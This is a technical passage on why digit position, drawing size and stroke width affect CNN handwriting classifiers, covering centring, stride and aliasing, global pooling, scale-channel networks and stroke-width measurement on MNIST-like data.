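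(24 × 1 + 36 × 11) / 60 = 7 pixels below the top

or 3 pixels above the middle of the box. The MNIST recipe puts the centre of mass in the middle of the frame, so this 7 occupies rows 8 to 27 of the 28. A page that centres the bounding box puts it in rows 5 to 24, three pixels too high. Since the bar is only two pixels thick, it misses its proper rows completely. For comparison, the mismatch that Yadav and Bottou found harmful was half a pixel.

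If the stem hangs from the right-hand end of the bar, the same calculation puts the centre of mass 3 pixels right of the middle of the box. Box centring then places the digit 3 pixels too far right as well as too high, and none of its 60 ink pixels overlaps the ink of the correctly centred version. Most people slant the stem of a 7 back under the bar, which removes most of the horizontal error but not the vertical one.

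The size of the error depends on the digit. A 0 has nearly the same position under either rule. Box centring puts a 9 too high, because most of its ink is in the loop at the top, and a 6 too low.

### What the last layers of a CNN do with position

A convolutional layer preserves the 7's three-pixel shift in its feature maps, but many CNNs, including LeNet-5, end with fully connected layers that weight each position separately. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* identifies these layers as the main source of sensitivity to shifts. The argument about weights and pixels also applies to these layers, with features in place of pixels.

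Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, measured how well CNNs recognize images in new positions after training with only one position. For training, they scaled images from several datasets, including MNIST, to 50×50 pixels and placed them all at the same spot on the left edge of a 224×224 black canvas. They then tested each network on the same images at other spots, so unfamiliar handwriting couldn't cause any of the errors. AlexNet and VGG16, when started from random weights, did no better than guessing on any of the datasets. Most of the other networks lost accuracy quickly when the images were moved a short distance. Only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets.

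A CNN can instead end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. This leaves one number per feature and no record of where the feature was. When Biscione and Bowers gave VGG16 such a layer, it scored 98%. ResNet-50 has this layer as standard but still failed the test. Its accuracy across the canvas formed a checkerboard pattern, which suggests that the way the network skips positions is a second cause.

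### Stride and the sampling theorem

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, worked out when global pooling makes a network invariant to shifts. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x. If the network evaluates the detector at every position, shifting the image shifts all the responses by the same distance. The sum Σ r(x) doesn't change, because it still has the same terms. Apart from effects at the border, a CNN built this way gives the same answer wherever a symbol is in the image, even if it has never been trained on that symbol.

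Most CNNs skip positions to save computation. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second response, and which ones it keeps depends on where the digit lies. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) gives a small example with max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each small window. The input is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which wraps around at the ends. Taking the larger value of each neighbouring pair gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. A stride of 2 keeps 0, 1, 0, 1, which adds up to 2. If the input moves by one pixel, the same layer keeps 1, 1, 1, 1, which adds up to 4.

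Shifting an image by a whole multiple of the stride doesn't affect the output, but strides multiply from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large CNN for photographs, at 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave its output unchanged. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications* shows the effect on MNIST with a small CNN that ends in global average pooling. With pooling windows of 2, 3 or 4 pixels, accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the window size and dipped in between.

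The sampling theorem from signal processing gives the condition under which skipping is safe. The sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. For a stride of 2, this means that the finest ripple in the feature map must be at least four pixels long. If the condition holds, the skipped responses can be recovered from the kept ones by interpolation:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

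where the xᵢ are the kept positions and B is a fixed interpolation function. Summing both sides over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is the same constant for every kept position. The left side doesn't change when the image shifts, so the sum of the kept responses can't change either. Azulay and Weiss call such a feature map shiftable. If the condition fails, fine detail turns into false coarse detail, an effect known as aliasing. A detector that responds only when a corner is exactly in the centre of its window is an example, because a stride of 2 keeps its response when the corner lies on an even pixel and loses it on an odd one.

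The standard remedy is to blur before skipping. Suppose the layer in Zhang's example first replaces each value with a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (¼ each). It then keeps 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original input and 0.75 four times for the shifted one, and both sets add up to 3.

But a CNN also applies a nonlinear function after nearly every layer. Azulay and Weiss show that this can undo the repair, using another small example with two signals that are identical except for a one-pixel shift.

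| Step | Signal | Its sum | Shifted signal | Its sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

The blur works as intended up to the third row, where the two signals still have the same sum. But one signal now has two 4s where the other has a 6, and the threshold lies between 4 and 6. The usual nonlinearity in CNNs is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Azulay and Weiss label the last step a ReLU with a bias of 5, but a standard ReLU applied after subtracting 5 would leave 1 instead of 6. The sums would differ in either case. Whether a blurred network is invariant therefore depends on the weights and thresholds it learns.

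Stride can also help, as Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) found for small CNNs on MNIST in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*. With a combined stride of 8, a digit that moves eight pixels moves only one place in the last feature map, so the movement affects a position-dependent final layer less. Skipping positions also loses little information on MNIST because neighbouring pixels are mostly alike. They padded the digits to 40×40 pixels and compared the networks' outputs before and after random shifts of up to 10 pixels, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of outputs are proportional. The similarity was 0.25 without stride, 0.45 with a combined stride of 8, and 0.65 with a combined stride of 4 plus blurring. Accuracy on unshifted digits ranged only from 99.2% to 99.4%, so an ordinary test score would have shown almost none of this difference.

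### How often one pixel changes the answer

To find out how common such failures are, Azulay and Weiss tested six CNNs that others had trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 1,000 test photographs, shifted or resized each by one pixel, and counted how often the network's top answer changed. In one version, they cut a random square out of the photograph, enlarged or shrank it to the size the network expects, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224×224 frame, and moved it by one pixel. A third version filled the background with blended colours, and a fourth changed the photograph's size by one pixel.

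Azulay and Weiss published exact figures for five of the networks on the first two versions. The answer changed for 5% to 14% of the cropped photographs and for 11% to 29% of those on a black frame. These are rates for an arbitrary one-pixel move, because they didn't look for the most damaging shift for each image. A small photograph on a black frame more closely resembles a digit drawn on an empty canvas than a cropped photograph does.

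The results are more puzzling because the networks had trained on randomly placed crops. A network was as likely to receive a training photograph as the same photograph shifted one pixel to the side, so it could have learned that the shift doesn't matter. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learned this only for photographs like those in the training set. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. A network can reach zero training error by tolerating shifts of such pictures, and training doesn't penalise it for failing on others.

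They tested this by measuring how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using features from ResNet50's last layers. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even though all of these were ordinary centred crops. In a further experiment with small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, extra augmentation mostly helped with images altered in the same way as the training images. If digits behave similarly, training on shifted MNIST digits will help a classifier more with a misplaced but well-proportioned 7 than with a misplaced 7 that is also unusually thick.

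Training on shifted digits works very well for MNIST. When Mouton and colleagues trained their CNNs on digits shifted by up to 8 pixels, the lowest similarity they measured rose to 0.97.

Biscione and Bowers are more optimistic than Azulay and Weiss about what a network can learn from shifted examples. In their experiments, after learning a digit at one spot on the canvas, CNNs pretrained on ImageNet recognised it at other spots far better than CNNs that started from random weights. Training on simpler images scattered over the canvas often produced this ability too, and it carried over to new classes of object, though how well depended on the images. Training on scattered MNIST digits helped a lot with an easy set of ten rendered objects, helped less with Japanese characters, and didn't help with pictures of clothing.

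These findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Biscione and Bowers moved objects across a large canvas and checked whether the network still recognised most of them, while Azulay and Weiss checked whether every answer stayed the same after a one-pixel shift. A network can pass the first test and fail the second. Biscione and Bowers also found that tolerance of shifts is fragile. A network that had scored at least 95% on rendered objects all over the canvas fell to 79.6% after further training with the same objects at one spot. Fine-tuning a shift-tolerant network on centred digits may therefore remove some of that tolerance.

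### Slant and rotation

MNIST digits keep the slant their writers gave them, so a classifier trained on them tolerates some slant and rotation. Rotating a 20-pixel-high digit about its middle by 5 degrees moves the top and bottom by about 0.9 pixels, which is consistent with Erden's classifier losing little accuracy at that angle. At 20 degrees the ends move 3.5 pixels, about as far as the badly centred 7. Slanting a digit moves each row sideways in proportion to its distance from the middle, by up to 3.6 pixels at 20 degrees.

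Shifting a digit never turns it into a different digit, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. A classifier invariant to all rotations would have to give both the same label, so one that distinguishes them can tolerate only a limited range of angles. The geometry doesn't determine where that range should end, and a 6 lying on its side has no obvious correct label.

Researchers have mostly used affNIST, a set of altered MNIST digits on a 40×40 frame, to study slant and rotation in digits. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) lists the alterations as shear by up to 40 degrees, scaling by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, a shift of up to eight pixels in each direction, and rotation by up to 20 degrees, at which a 6 is still clearly recognizable.

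*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) made the affNIST test well known. Each capsule in the paper's network outputs a vector whose length represents the probability that a part is present and whose direction represents the part's pose. A routing procedure sends each capsule's output mainly to the capsules in the next layer whose output it predicts well. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a CNN on ordinary MNIST digits placed at random in the larger frame that affNIST uses, so both networks had seen shifted digits but none with added rotation, shear or scaling. The two had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered digits, 99.23% and 99.22%, but the capsule network classified 79% of the affNIST digits correctly and the CNN 66%.

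Later work gave a different explanation for this result, which had looked like good evidence for capsules. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, removed the routing and raised the score to 93.21%. Then Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, pointed out that the CNN in the 2017 comparison ended in fully connected layers. They built a CNN with two convolutional layers followed by global average pooling, which scored 94.11% with less than a sixth of the old CNN's parameters. Filter size also mattered, as the original capsule network scored 61% with 3×3 filters and 79% with the 9×9 filters that Sabour and colleagues had used.

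*RobCaps* (2023) nevertheless reports that a CNN did much worse on affNIST than a deep capsule network with similar accuracy on MNIST. Given Gu and colleagues' results, this comparison is weak evidence about capsules in general unless the CNN is also among the stronger CNNs on affNIST.

Global average pooling is a remedy for shifts, but it can also help with rotated digits, probably because a small rotation moves each part of the digit by a slightly different distance but hardly changes the part itself. Azulay and Weiss extended their proof to cases like this, where regions of an image shift separately, and showed that the pooled sum is still unchanged if the feature map is shiftable. Pooling can't help once the filters stop responding to the tilted strokes. On photographs, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications* found that accuracy fell steadily between 0 and 20 degrees of rotation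 with or without the extra pooling. Since affNIST combines four alterations in each image, its scores don't show how much of the improvement on digits came from handling rotation.

### Networks designed to tolerate shifts

To fix this, Zhang put a blur before the skipping step in several standard CNNs and retrained them. On CIFAR-10, without augmentation, a VGG network gave the same answer for two random shifts of an image 88.1% of the time without the blur and 98.1% of the time with the widest blur. Its accuracy on shifted images rose from 87.4% to 93.0%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's agreement rose by at most 2.1 percentage points. Its accuracy also improved slightly, which Zhang hadn't expected because blurring removes information. When Azulay and Weiss ran their own test on blurred networks, shifting a small photograph by one pixel on a black frame still changed about 15% of the answers, which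 they attribute to the networks' nonlinearities.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) deals with the nonlinearities directly. Its network enlarges each feature map, applies the nonlinear function, filters out the high frequencies the function created, and then shrinks the map again. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information between them. Vision transformers normally receive a code for each patch's position, but Michaeli and Soudry left this out. Random whole-pixel shifts left 99.5% of the network's answers unchanged, compared with 91.4% for the ordinary version, and accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, at 81.8% and 82.0%. Training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same eight graphics processors.

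The 99.5% figure is for cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves the frame on one side comes back on the other. A real camera movement brings new content into view. Under realistic shifts of up to six pixels, the alias-free network was still the most robust of those tested, but its accuracy fell. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a realistic one-pixel shift changed about 1% of the answers from another CNN designed to withstand cyclic shifts. The figure was 5.6% for OpenCLIP, even though it learned from about two billion captioned images.

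If a digit is drawn on a blank background and stays entirely inside the frame, a cyclic shift produces the same image as a realistic one, because only blank pixels leave one side and enter the other. The results for cyclic shifts should therefore apply better to digits than to photographs, though none of these experiments tested an alias-free network on drawings.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications*, from April 2026, adds global average pooling to VGG16 and retrains only the final part of the network. On 160 ImageNet classes, with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction, the original network's accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points relative to centred images. A version with pooling at several depths lost 5 points, with almost the same average accuracy as the original (63.6% compared with 64%). A simpler version with a single pooling layer near the end lost 6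 points but had a higher average accuracy, 66.4%, and needed only 82,080 trainable weights instead of 5.2 million. Neither version removes the stride, and on MNIST digits enlarged to 128×128 pixels or more, the multi-depth version still had regular bands of slightly lower accuracy.

Shifman and Weiss change the network's input and leave the network as it is. Their method scores every possible crop of a photograph by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the photograph moves by a pixel, the same crop usually scores highest again, so the network receives exactly the same input. The rule doesn't have to find the object, and even scores computed from a fixed random pattern work. For DINOv2, another large pretrained model, the share of answers that stayed the same after a random one-pixel shift rose from 97.6% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.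 Centring a digit by its centre of mass works on the same principle. The rule depends only on the ink, so the same 7 drawn in two places on a canvas becomes the same 28×28 image, apart from rounding.

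## Why the size of the drawing matters

Centring a drawing by its centre of mass corrects its position but doesn't change its size. Convolution doesn't help with size either, because a CNN applies each filter at every position but at only one fixed size in pixels.

### One loop at two sizes

Take a round 0 drawn with a 2-pixel stroke, once 7 pixels high and once 20 pixels high, and centre a 5×5 filter on the stroke at the top of the loop. The middle of the stroke follows a circle with a radius of 2.5 pixels in the small 0 and 9 pixels in the large one. Across the width of the filter, the line turns through an angle of

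2 arcsin(2.5 / r)

where r is the radius. For the small loop this is 180 degrees, so the filter covers a complete arch. For the large loop it is 32 degrees, and the line drops only 0.35 pixels between the middle of the filter and its edge. On a pixel grid that is almost a straight horizontal bar, much like the top of a 7. To cover the same arch on the large 0, the filter would have to be 18 pixels wide.

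Deeper layers cover more of the image. A second layer of 5×5 filters, after averaging in 2×2 blocks, combines information from 14×14 pixels, which is enough to cover the small 0 but not the large one. The network can therefore learn to recognise both, but through different filters in different layers. Training on one size fits only the weights that this size uses. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, describe this as a preferred scale, which follows from the filter size, the number of layers and the pooling.

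They also derive an exact relation between the size of the image and the size of the filter. Let f(x) be the original image, f(x/s) the same image enlarged by a factor s, and h the filter. Convolving the enlarged image with the filter gives, at position x,

∫ f((x − u)/s) h(u) du = ∫ f(x/s − v) s² h(sv) dv

after the substitution u = sv. The right-hand side is the original image convolved with s²h(sv), which is a copy of h made s times narrower, with the same total weight. Apart from the larger feature map, drawing a digit twice as high has the same effect on a convolutional layer as leaving the digit alone and halving the width of every filter. Global average pooling, which helps so much with shifts, can't repair this, because it only averages the responses of filters that are now the wrong size.

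### Photographs smaller than the network expects

Azulay and Weiss show a photograph that InceptionResNetV2 recognises until it is enlarged by a single pixel, when the score for the correct class drops sharply. They also repeated their one-pixel tests with photographs shrunk to various sizes within the frame. When a photograph was about 220 pixels across, close to the 224-pixel input width of two of the three networks, the top answer changed about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, it changed about 30% of the time for the two more modern networks.

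Azulay and Weiss attribute the increase to a mismatch between object sizes in training and testing. They marked the eyes of the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet by hand and found that the distance between them varies little from picture to picture. Cropping a test photograph like the training photographs keeps the dog at a familiar size, but shrinking the photograph and placing it in a larger frame doesn't. Some of the increase may have a simpler cause, since one pixel is 1% of the width of a 100-pixel photograph but less than 0.5% of a 220-pixel one.

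An experiment with small photographs from CIFAR-10 shows that tolerance of shifts and tolerance of size changes are separate properties. Azulay and Weiss trained a CNN without any stride and tested it on photographs at sizes absent from its training data. As the theory predicts, shifting the photographs didn't change its answers at all. But a network can give the same wrong answer at every position, so counting changed answers doesn't measure how much accuracy falls when the size changes.

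### Digits from 10 to 160 pixels high

Jansson and Lindeberg measured how size affects digit classification. They built a dataset called MNIST Large Scale by scaling MNIST digits by factors from ½ to 8 and centering them in a 112×112-pixel frame. Most MNIST digits are 20 pixels high, so the new ones range from about 10 to 160 pixels, and the largest don't fit in the frame. The researchers used smoothing and a soft threshold to remove most of the jagged edges that enlargement creates.

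Their ordinary CNN has eight convolutional layers with 3×3 filters. They made it this deep because a shallower network couldn't have covered the largest digits. They trained separate copies on 50,000 digits of a single size (20, 40 or 80 pixels), and one copy on a mixture of sizes from 20 to 80 pixels. An earlier paper from the same project, *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales* (2020), lists the accuracy at 17 test sizes, averaged over three training runs. The table gives ten of these sizes, with heights rounded to the nearest pixel. The last column is for a scale-channel network, a design explained below.

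| Height of test digits | CNN, trained at 20 pixels | CNN, trained at 40 | CNN, trained at 80 | CNN, trained at 20 to 80 | Scale-channel network, trained at 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 61.8% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 67.3% | 98.7% |
| 14 | 96.1% | 22.2% | 11.3% | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| 17 | 98.7% | 33.4% | 12.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 53.6% | 13.6% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| 24 | 98.5% | 80.7% | 16.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
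| 28 | 85.4% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 40 | 36.8% | 99.4% | 44.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 57 | 22.4% | 90.3% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 80 | 14.5% | 40.9% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 160 | 10.7% | 16.7% | 47.6% | 38.2% | 79.2% |

A CNN trained on digits of one size classified digits of that size about as accurately as any network in the study. Doubling the height of the digits lowered the first CNN's accuracy from 99.3% to 36.8%, and at four times the height it did little better than guessing. Enlarging the digits by a factor of 1.4 reduced accuracy more than shrinking them by the same factor, whichever size the CNN was trained on.

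Within about 20% of the training size, however, the first CNN in the table loses less than one percentage point, so some tests make size look almost harmless. Mu and Gilmer's baseline lost 3.2 points on the scaled digits of MNIST-C, as much as the first CNN loses when digits shrink from 20 pixels to 14. The affNIST digits differ from MNIST's by at most 20% in size. Both tests use sizes at which accuracy falls only slightly, so their results are consistent with the collapse at double height.

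A fixed canvas can easily produce drawings outside that range. In the earlier example of one brush and three drawings, shrinking the whole canvas gave digits 7, 20 and 26 pixels high. Accuracy drops from 98.5% at 24 pixels to 85.4% at 28, and the 26-pixel digit falls between those heights. The 7-pixel digit is smaller than any in the table, and the first CNN already misreads more than a third of the digits at 10 pixels. These figures may not hold for a web page, partly because the frame is larger and partly because enlarging an MNIST digit also thickens its strokes, whereas a visitor's brush draws a 2-pixel line at every height.

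Training on a mixture of sizes works well inside the range of the mixture. The CNN trained this way (fifth column) averaged 99.1% on test digits from 20 to 80 pixels. The mixture gave hardly any benefit on smaller digits, so a network that has learned to give a 20-pixel 3 and a 40-pixel 3 the same label hasn't learned a general rule about size. Compared with the CNN trained only at 20 pixels, this one did somewhat better at 10 pixels and somewhat worse at 14, and their averages over test sizes from 10 to 20 pixels were almost identical (88.2% and 88.3%).

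### One network applied at seventeen sizes

A scale-channel network has such a rule built in. It makes 17 copies of the image, each resized by a different factor, and runs every copy through the same small CNN. Each copy and its run through the CNN form one channel, which produces ten scores, one per digit. For each digit, the network takes the highest score across the channels or, in another version, the average.

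Suppose the small CNN has learned to read digits 20 pixels high. If a visitor draws a 40-pixel digit, the channel that halves the image produces a 20-pixel digit, and the CNN can read it. More formally, let φ(s, f) be the scores from the channel that rescales image f by a factor s. Enlarging the image by t before the channel rescales it by s is the same as rescaling it once by st, so

φ(s, f enlarged by t) = φ(st, f)

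Changing the size of the drawing only moves the scores from one channel to another. With infinitely many channels, the full set of scores would stay the same, and so would its maximum. With 17 channels, some scores move off one end of the range and new ones enter at the other. This is harmless if the CNN gives low scores to digits that are far too large or too small. Jansson and Lindeberg expect the CNN to learn to do this when all the channels train together from the start.

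The experiment confirmed this. The version that takes the maximum, trained only on 20-pixel digits, scored between 98.7% and 99.4% at every test size from 10 to 80 pixels. Between 20 and 80 pixels, its average accuracy hardly depended on the size of the training digits. It has about 70,000 parameters, compared with 90,000 for the ordinary CNN, but it runs its small CNN 17 times for each image. Jansson and Lindeberg also examined which channel had supplied the winning score and found that the selected scale rose in proportion to the height of the digit.

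The rule for combining the channels was essential. In a third version, a fully connected layer learned how to weight the scores from all the channels. This network was no better than an ordinary CNN at unfamiliar sizes and sometimes far worse than guessing. After training on 80-pixel digits, it read only 1.1% of 17-pixel digits correctly. Like the untrained weights for MNIST's blank corners, the weights for channels that contribute nothing useful at the training size can take almost any value without increasing the training error. Those weights then cause errors on digits of other sizes. Adding more channels made the problem worse.

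Each channel in the successful versions processes only a fixed window around the centre of its copy, so an enlarged copy shows the middle of the drawing in detail and a reduced copy shows all of it coarsely. Jansson and Lindeberg also tried applying the small CNN across the whole of every copy. Trained on 20-pixel digits, this version scored 98.4% on 40-pixel digits but only 93.5% at 80 pixels and 84.6% at 10. They suspect that fragments of enlarged digits produce high scores for the wrong class, as when part of a greatly enlarged 8 looks like a 0.

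### Rescaling the filters instead

The relation between image size and filter size suggests another design, which keeps the image as it is and applies every filter at several widths. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, build each filter from derivatives of a Gaussian blur. If L is the image blurred with a Gaussian of width σ, a layer computes

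C₀ + σ(C₁Lₓ + C₂Lᵧ) + ½σ²(C₃Lₓₓ + 2C₄Lₓᵧ + C₅Lᵧᵧ)

where the subscripts of L denote derivatives and the C's are learned weights. The network learns one set of weights and uses it in several channels, each with a different σ. The factors σ and σ² keep the channels comparable. When an image doubles in size, a blurred edge becomes twice as wide and its slope half as steep, but the matching channel has twice the σ, so the product is unchanged.

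Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained these networks at one size and tested them from half to double that size. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, networks with one channel and with seven all scored about 93% at the training size. The one-channel network's accuracy fell rapidly at smaller and larger sizes. With seven channels, accuracy stayed almost level up to double size and dropped by 4 to 7 points at half size. The networks differ mainly in the number of channels, so the comparison is clean. On photographs from CIFAR-10, the multi-channel networks scored 85% to 86% at the training size and lost 7 to 10 points at half and double size.

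Deeper networks were more accurate. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) added connections that pass each block's input directly to its output, which made it practical to train 18 layers instead of six. Accuracy at the training size rose to 94.3% on Fashion-MNIST and about 92% on CIFAR-10. At sizes not seen in training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by as much as 12 points. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, the networks that combined their channels by a maximum or a smoothed maximum lost no accuracy up to double size, but all versions lost roughly 9 to 11.5 points at half size.

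A network can handle changes in size without losing much ordinary accuracy. On the standard STL-10 test, a one-channel version with 2.1 million parameters reached 89.4%, two points below the best of the networks compared, which has 11 million. None of these later experiments used handwriting, though, and clothes and photographs contain texture that digits lack.

### Where scale invariance stops

Shrinking an image destroys detail that enlarging it later can't restore. If a digit 20 pixels high is shrunk to 7, a two-pixel gap between its strokes becomes 0.7 pixels wide, too narrow to show up as a row of blank pixels. A scale channel can magnify the digit back to 20 pixels, but the gap stays blurred. Perzanowski and Lindeberg suspect that this loss caused the drop in accuracy at half size in all their experiments, although for photographs the mirrored borders that filled the frame may also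 have contributed.

CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to classify after resizing because they are only 32 pixels across and tightly cropped, so shrinking them removes detail and enlarging them pushes part of the object out of the frame. When Jansson and Lindeberg tested scale channels on them, accuracy at half size was above 70%, compared with about 40% for an ordinary CNN. At double size it was about 50%, compared with about 30%. The channels clearly improved accuracy but did not come close to making the network scale-invariant.

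A digit can also be too large for the frame. In MNIST Large Scale, digits usually fit up to a height of about 113 pixels. At 160 pixels, parts of the digit are missing, and even the best scale-channel networks scored below 90%.

Position matters too, because these channels enlarge the image around its centre. A small digit in a corner moves further out as the image grows and leaves the window before it reaches a readable size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg's 2024 networks handle off-centre objects by taking the highest response over all positions as well as all scales. The networks' accuracy changed with size in much the same way for clothes placed at random in the frame as for centred clothes.

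In many people's handwriting, a small o and a capital O differ only in size, as do c and C, s and S, and x and X. A classifier that is fully invariant to scale has to give both letters in such a pair the same label, and so does one that receives every character cropped and scaled to the same height. Digit classifiers don't have this problem because no two digits differ only in size. People tell the letters in these pairs apart by comparing them with neighbouring letters or a ruled line. A single o on an empty canvas has neither, and its height in pixels may reflect only how large the visitor chose to draw.

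## Why stroke width matters

Cropping and rescaling the 70-pixel drawing in the canvas example gives it the right height but leaves its strokes 5.7 pixels wide. A scale-channel network can't correct this either. The channel that shrinks the strokes to 2 pixels also shrinks the digit to a height of 7 pixels, and no channel produces a digit 20 pixels high with 2-pixel strokes.

Stroke width also differs from position and size in a more basic way, because thickening a stroke puts ink on blank pixels, including those that separate one part of the digit from another. Shifting or enlarging a digit moves its ink around, which a network can in principle undo.

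### More ink, and edges farther apart

The amount of ink is roughly the length of the stroke times its width. The 7 from the centring example has 2-pixel strokes and 60 pixels of ink. With 4-pixel strokes in the same bounding box, 12 pixels wide and 20 high, it has 12 × 4 = 48 pixels in the bar and 4 × 16 = 64 in the stem, for a total of 112.

In a fully connected network, each of the 52 extra pixels adds its own weight to the sum in every hidden unit. The network learned those weights from digits that were often blank there. A linear classifier, for instance, tends to have negative weights for "0" in the middle of the frame, where most other digits have ink and zeros don't. A thicker stroke brings the ink of a 0 closer to those pixels.

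In a CNN, the distance between the two edges of a stroke matters as well. Take a filter with the weights −1, 1, 1, −1 and slide it sideways across a vertical stroke, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank:

| Stroke width | Responses from left to right | Highest response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0, 2, 0, −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 6 | −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |

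The 2-pixel stroke produces a single strong response. The 6-pixel stroke produces two responses half as strong, one near each edge, with nothing in between, so the next layer receives two weak lines instead of one strong line. If the network subtracts 1 from every response and then applies a ReLU, this filter outputs zero for every stroke width except 2 pixels. A trained network has many filters, some of which will respond to wider strokes, so it needn't fail this completely. But training adjusts the later layers only to the combinations of responses that the training digits produce.

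Global average pooling, the remedy for shifts, doesn't remove the effect of stroke width, because it averages the altered responses. When a stroke thickens, the average rises in a feature map that marks solid ink. It stays about the same in a map that marks edges, since the stroke still has two edges.

Strokes narrower than one pixel cause a different problem. They turn out faint because the MNIST recipe makes partly covered pixels grey. A horizontal stroke 0.8 pixels wide gives one row of pixels with the value 0.8 if it falls inside that row, or two rows of 0.4 if it is centred on the boundary between them. The filter above, rotated to match the stroke, responds with 0.8 in both cases, compared with 2 for a 2-pixel stroke.

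### How an 8 loses its holes

If the three horizontal strokes of an 8 that is 20 pixels high all have width w, each of its two holes is

(20 − 3w) / 2

pixels high. That is 7 pixels for w = 2, 4 pixels for w = 4, and only about 1.4 pixels for the 5.7-pixel strokes of the small drawing. At w ≈ 6.7 the holes are gone. A narrow 8 closes from the sides even earlier. If it is 12 pixels wide, its holes are 12 − 2w pixels wide and disappear at w = 6.

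As a hole shrinks, the pixel grid blurs it before it closes. A hole 1.4 pixels high contains a completely blank row of pixels in only about 40% of its possible positions on the grid. After the 2×2 averaging in *MNIST Digit Recognizer*, a hole of that height can't leave any block completely blank.

Thick strokes affect some digits much more than others. A 0 as tall as an 8 has only two horizontal strokes, so at w = 5.7 its hole is still 8.6 pixels high, and a 1 has no hole. An average over all ten digits could therefore hide a large drop in accuracy on 8s.

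Wide strokes may destroy information as well as look unfamiliar to a network. *Handwriting Trajectory Recovery with Diffusion Models* (2026) provides some evidence from a related task, reconstructing the path of the pen from a finished image. The paper varies stroke width because width affects the places where strokes meet or cross. It compares methods trained on strokes 1, 2 and 3 pixels wide and tests each width separately. Every method does worse as the strokes get wider, and unfamiliarity can't explain the decline because the training covered all three widths. A classifier needs less information, though, because it only has to name the character, not recover the order and direction of the strokes.

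### Measuring and changing the width

A drawn line varies in width along its length, so a single figure for the whole digit has to be some kind of average. Castro and colleagues calculate it in five steps:

1. Enlarge the 28×28 image, for example fourfold to 112×112 pixels.
2. Make every pixel either ink or blank. The threshold is half of that image's own intensity range, so that thin or faint digits don't vanish.
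3. Compute the distance from each ink pixel to the nearest point on the edge of the stroke (the distance transform).
4. Find the skeleton, the line of points that are equally far from two or more points on the edge. It runs along the middle of the strokes.
5. Average the distances along the skeleton and double the result.

The distance at a skeleton point is half the local stroke width, so the last step doubles it. For example, a 3-pixel stroke is 12 pixels wide after fourfold enlargement, and its skeleton lies 6 pixels from either edge. Doubling that distance and dividing by 4 gives the original width of 3 pixels. Without the enlargement in the first step, the measured width of a vertical or horizontal stroke would always be a whole number of pixels, which is too coarse for strokes only two or three pixels wide.

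*Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (2025) uses the largest distance from any ink pixel to the nearest blank one to limit digit thickness in an image-generation experiment. This distance is strictly between 2 and 3 pixels for 21,405 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits. It often occurs at a crossing. Where two strokes of width w cross at right angles, the centre of the crossing is w/√2 from the nearest blank corner rather than w/2, so this measure overestimates the half-width by 41%. Crossings affect the skeleton average less because they are a small part of it.

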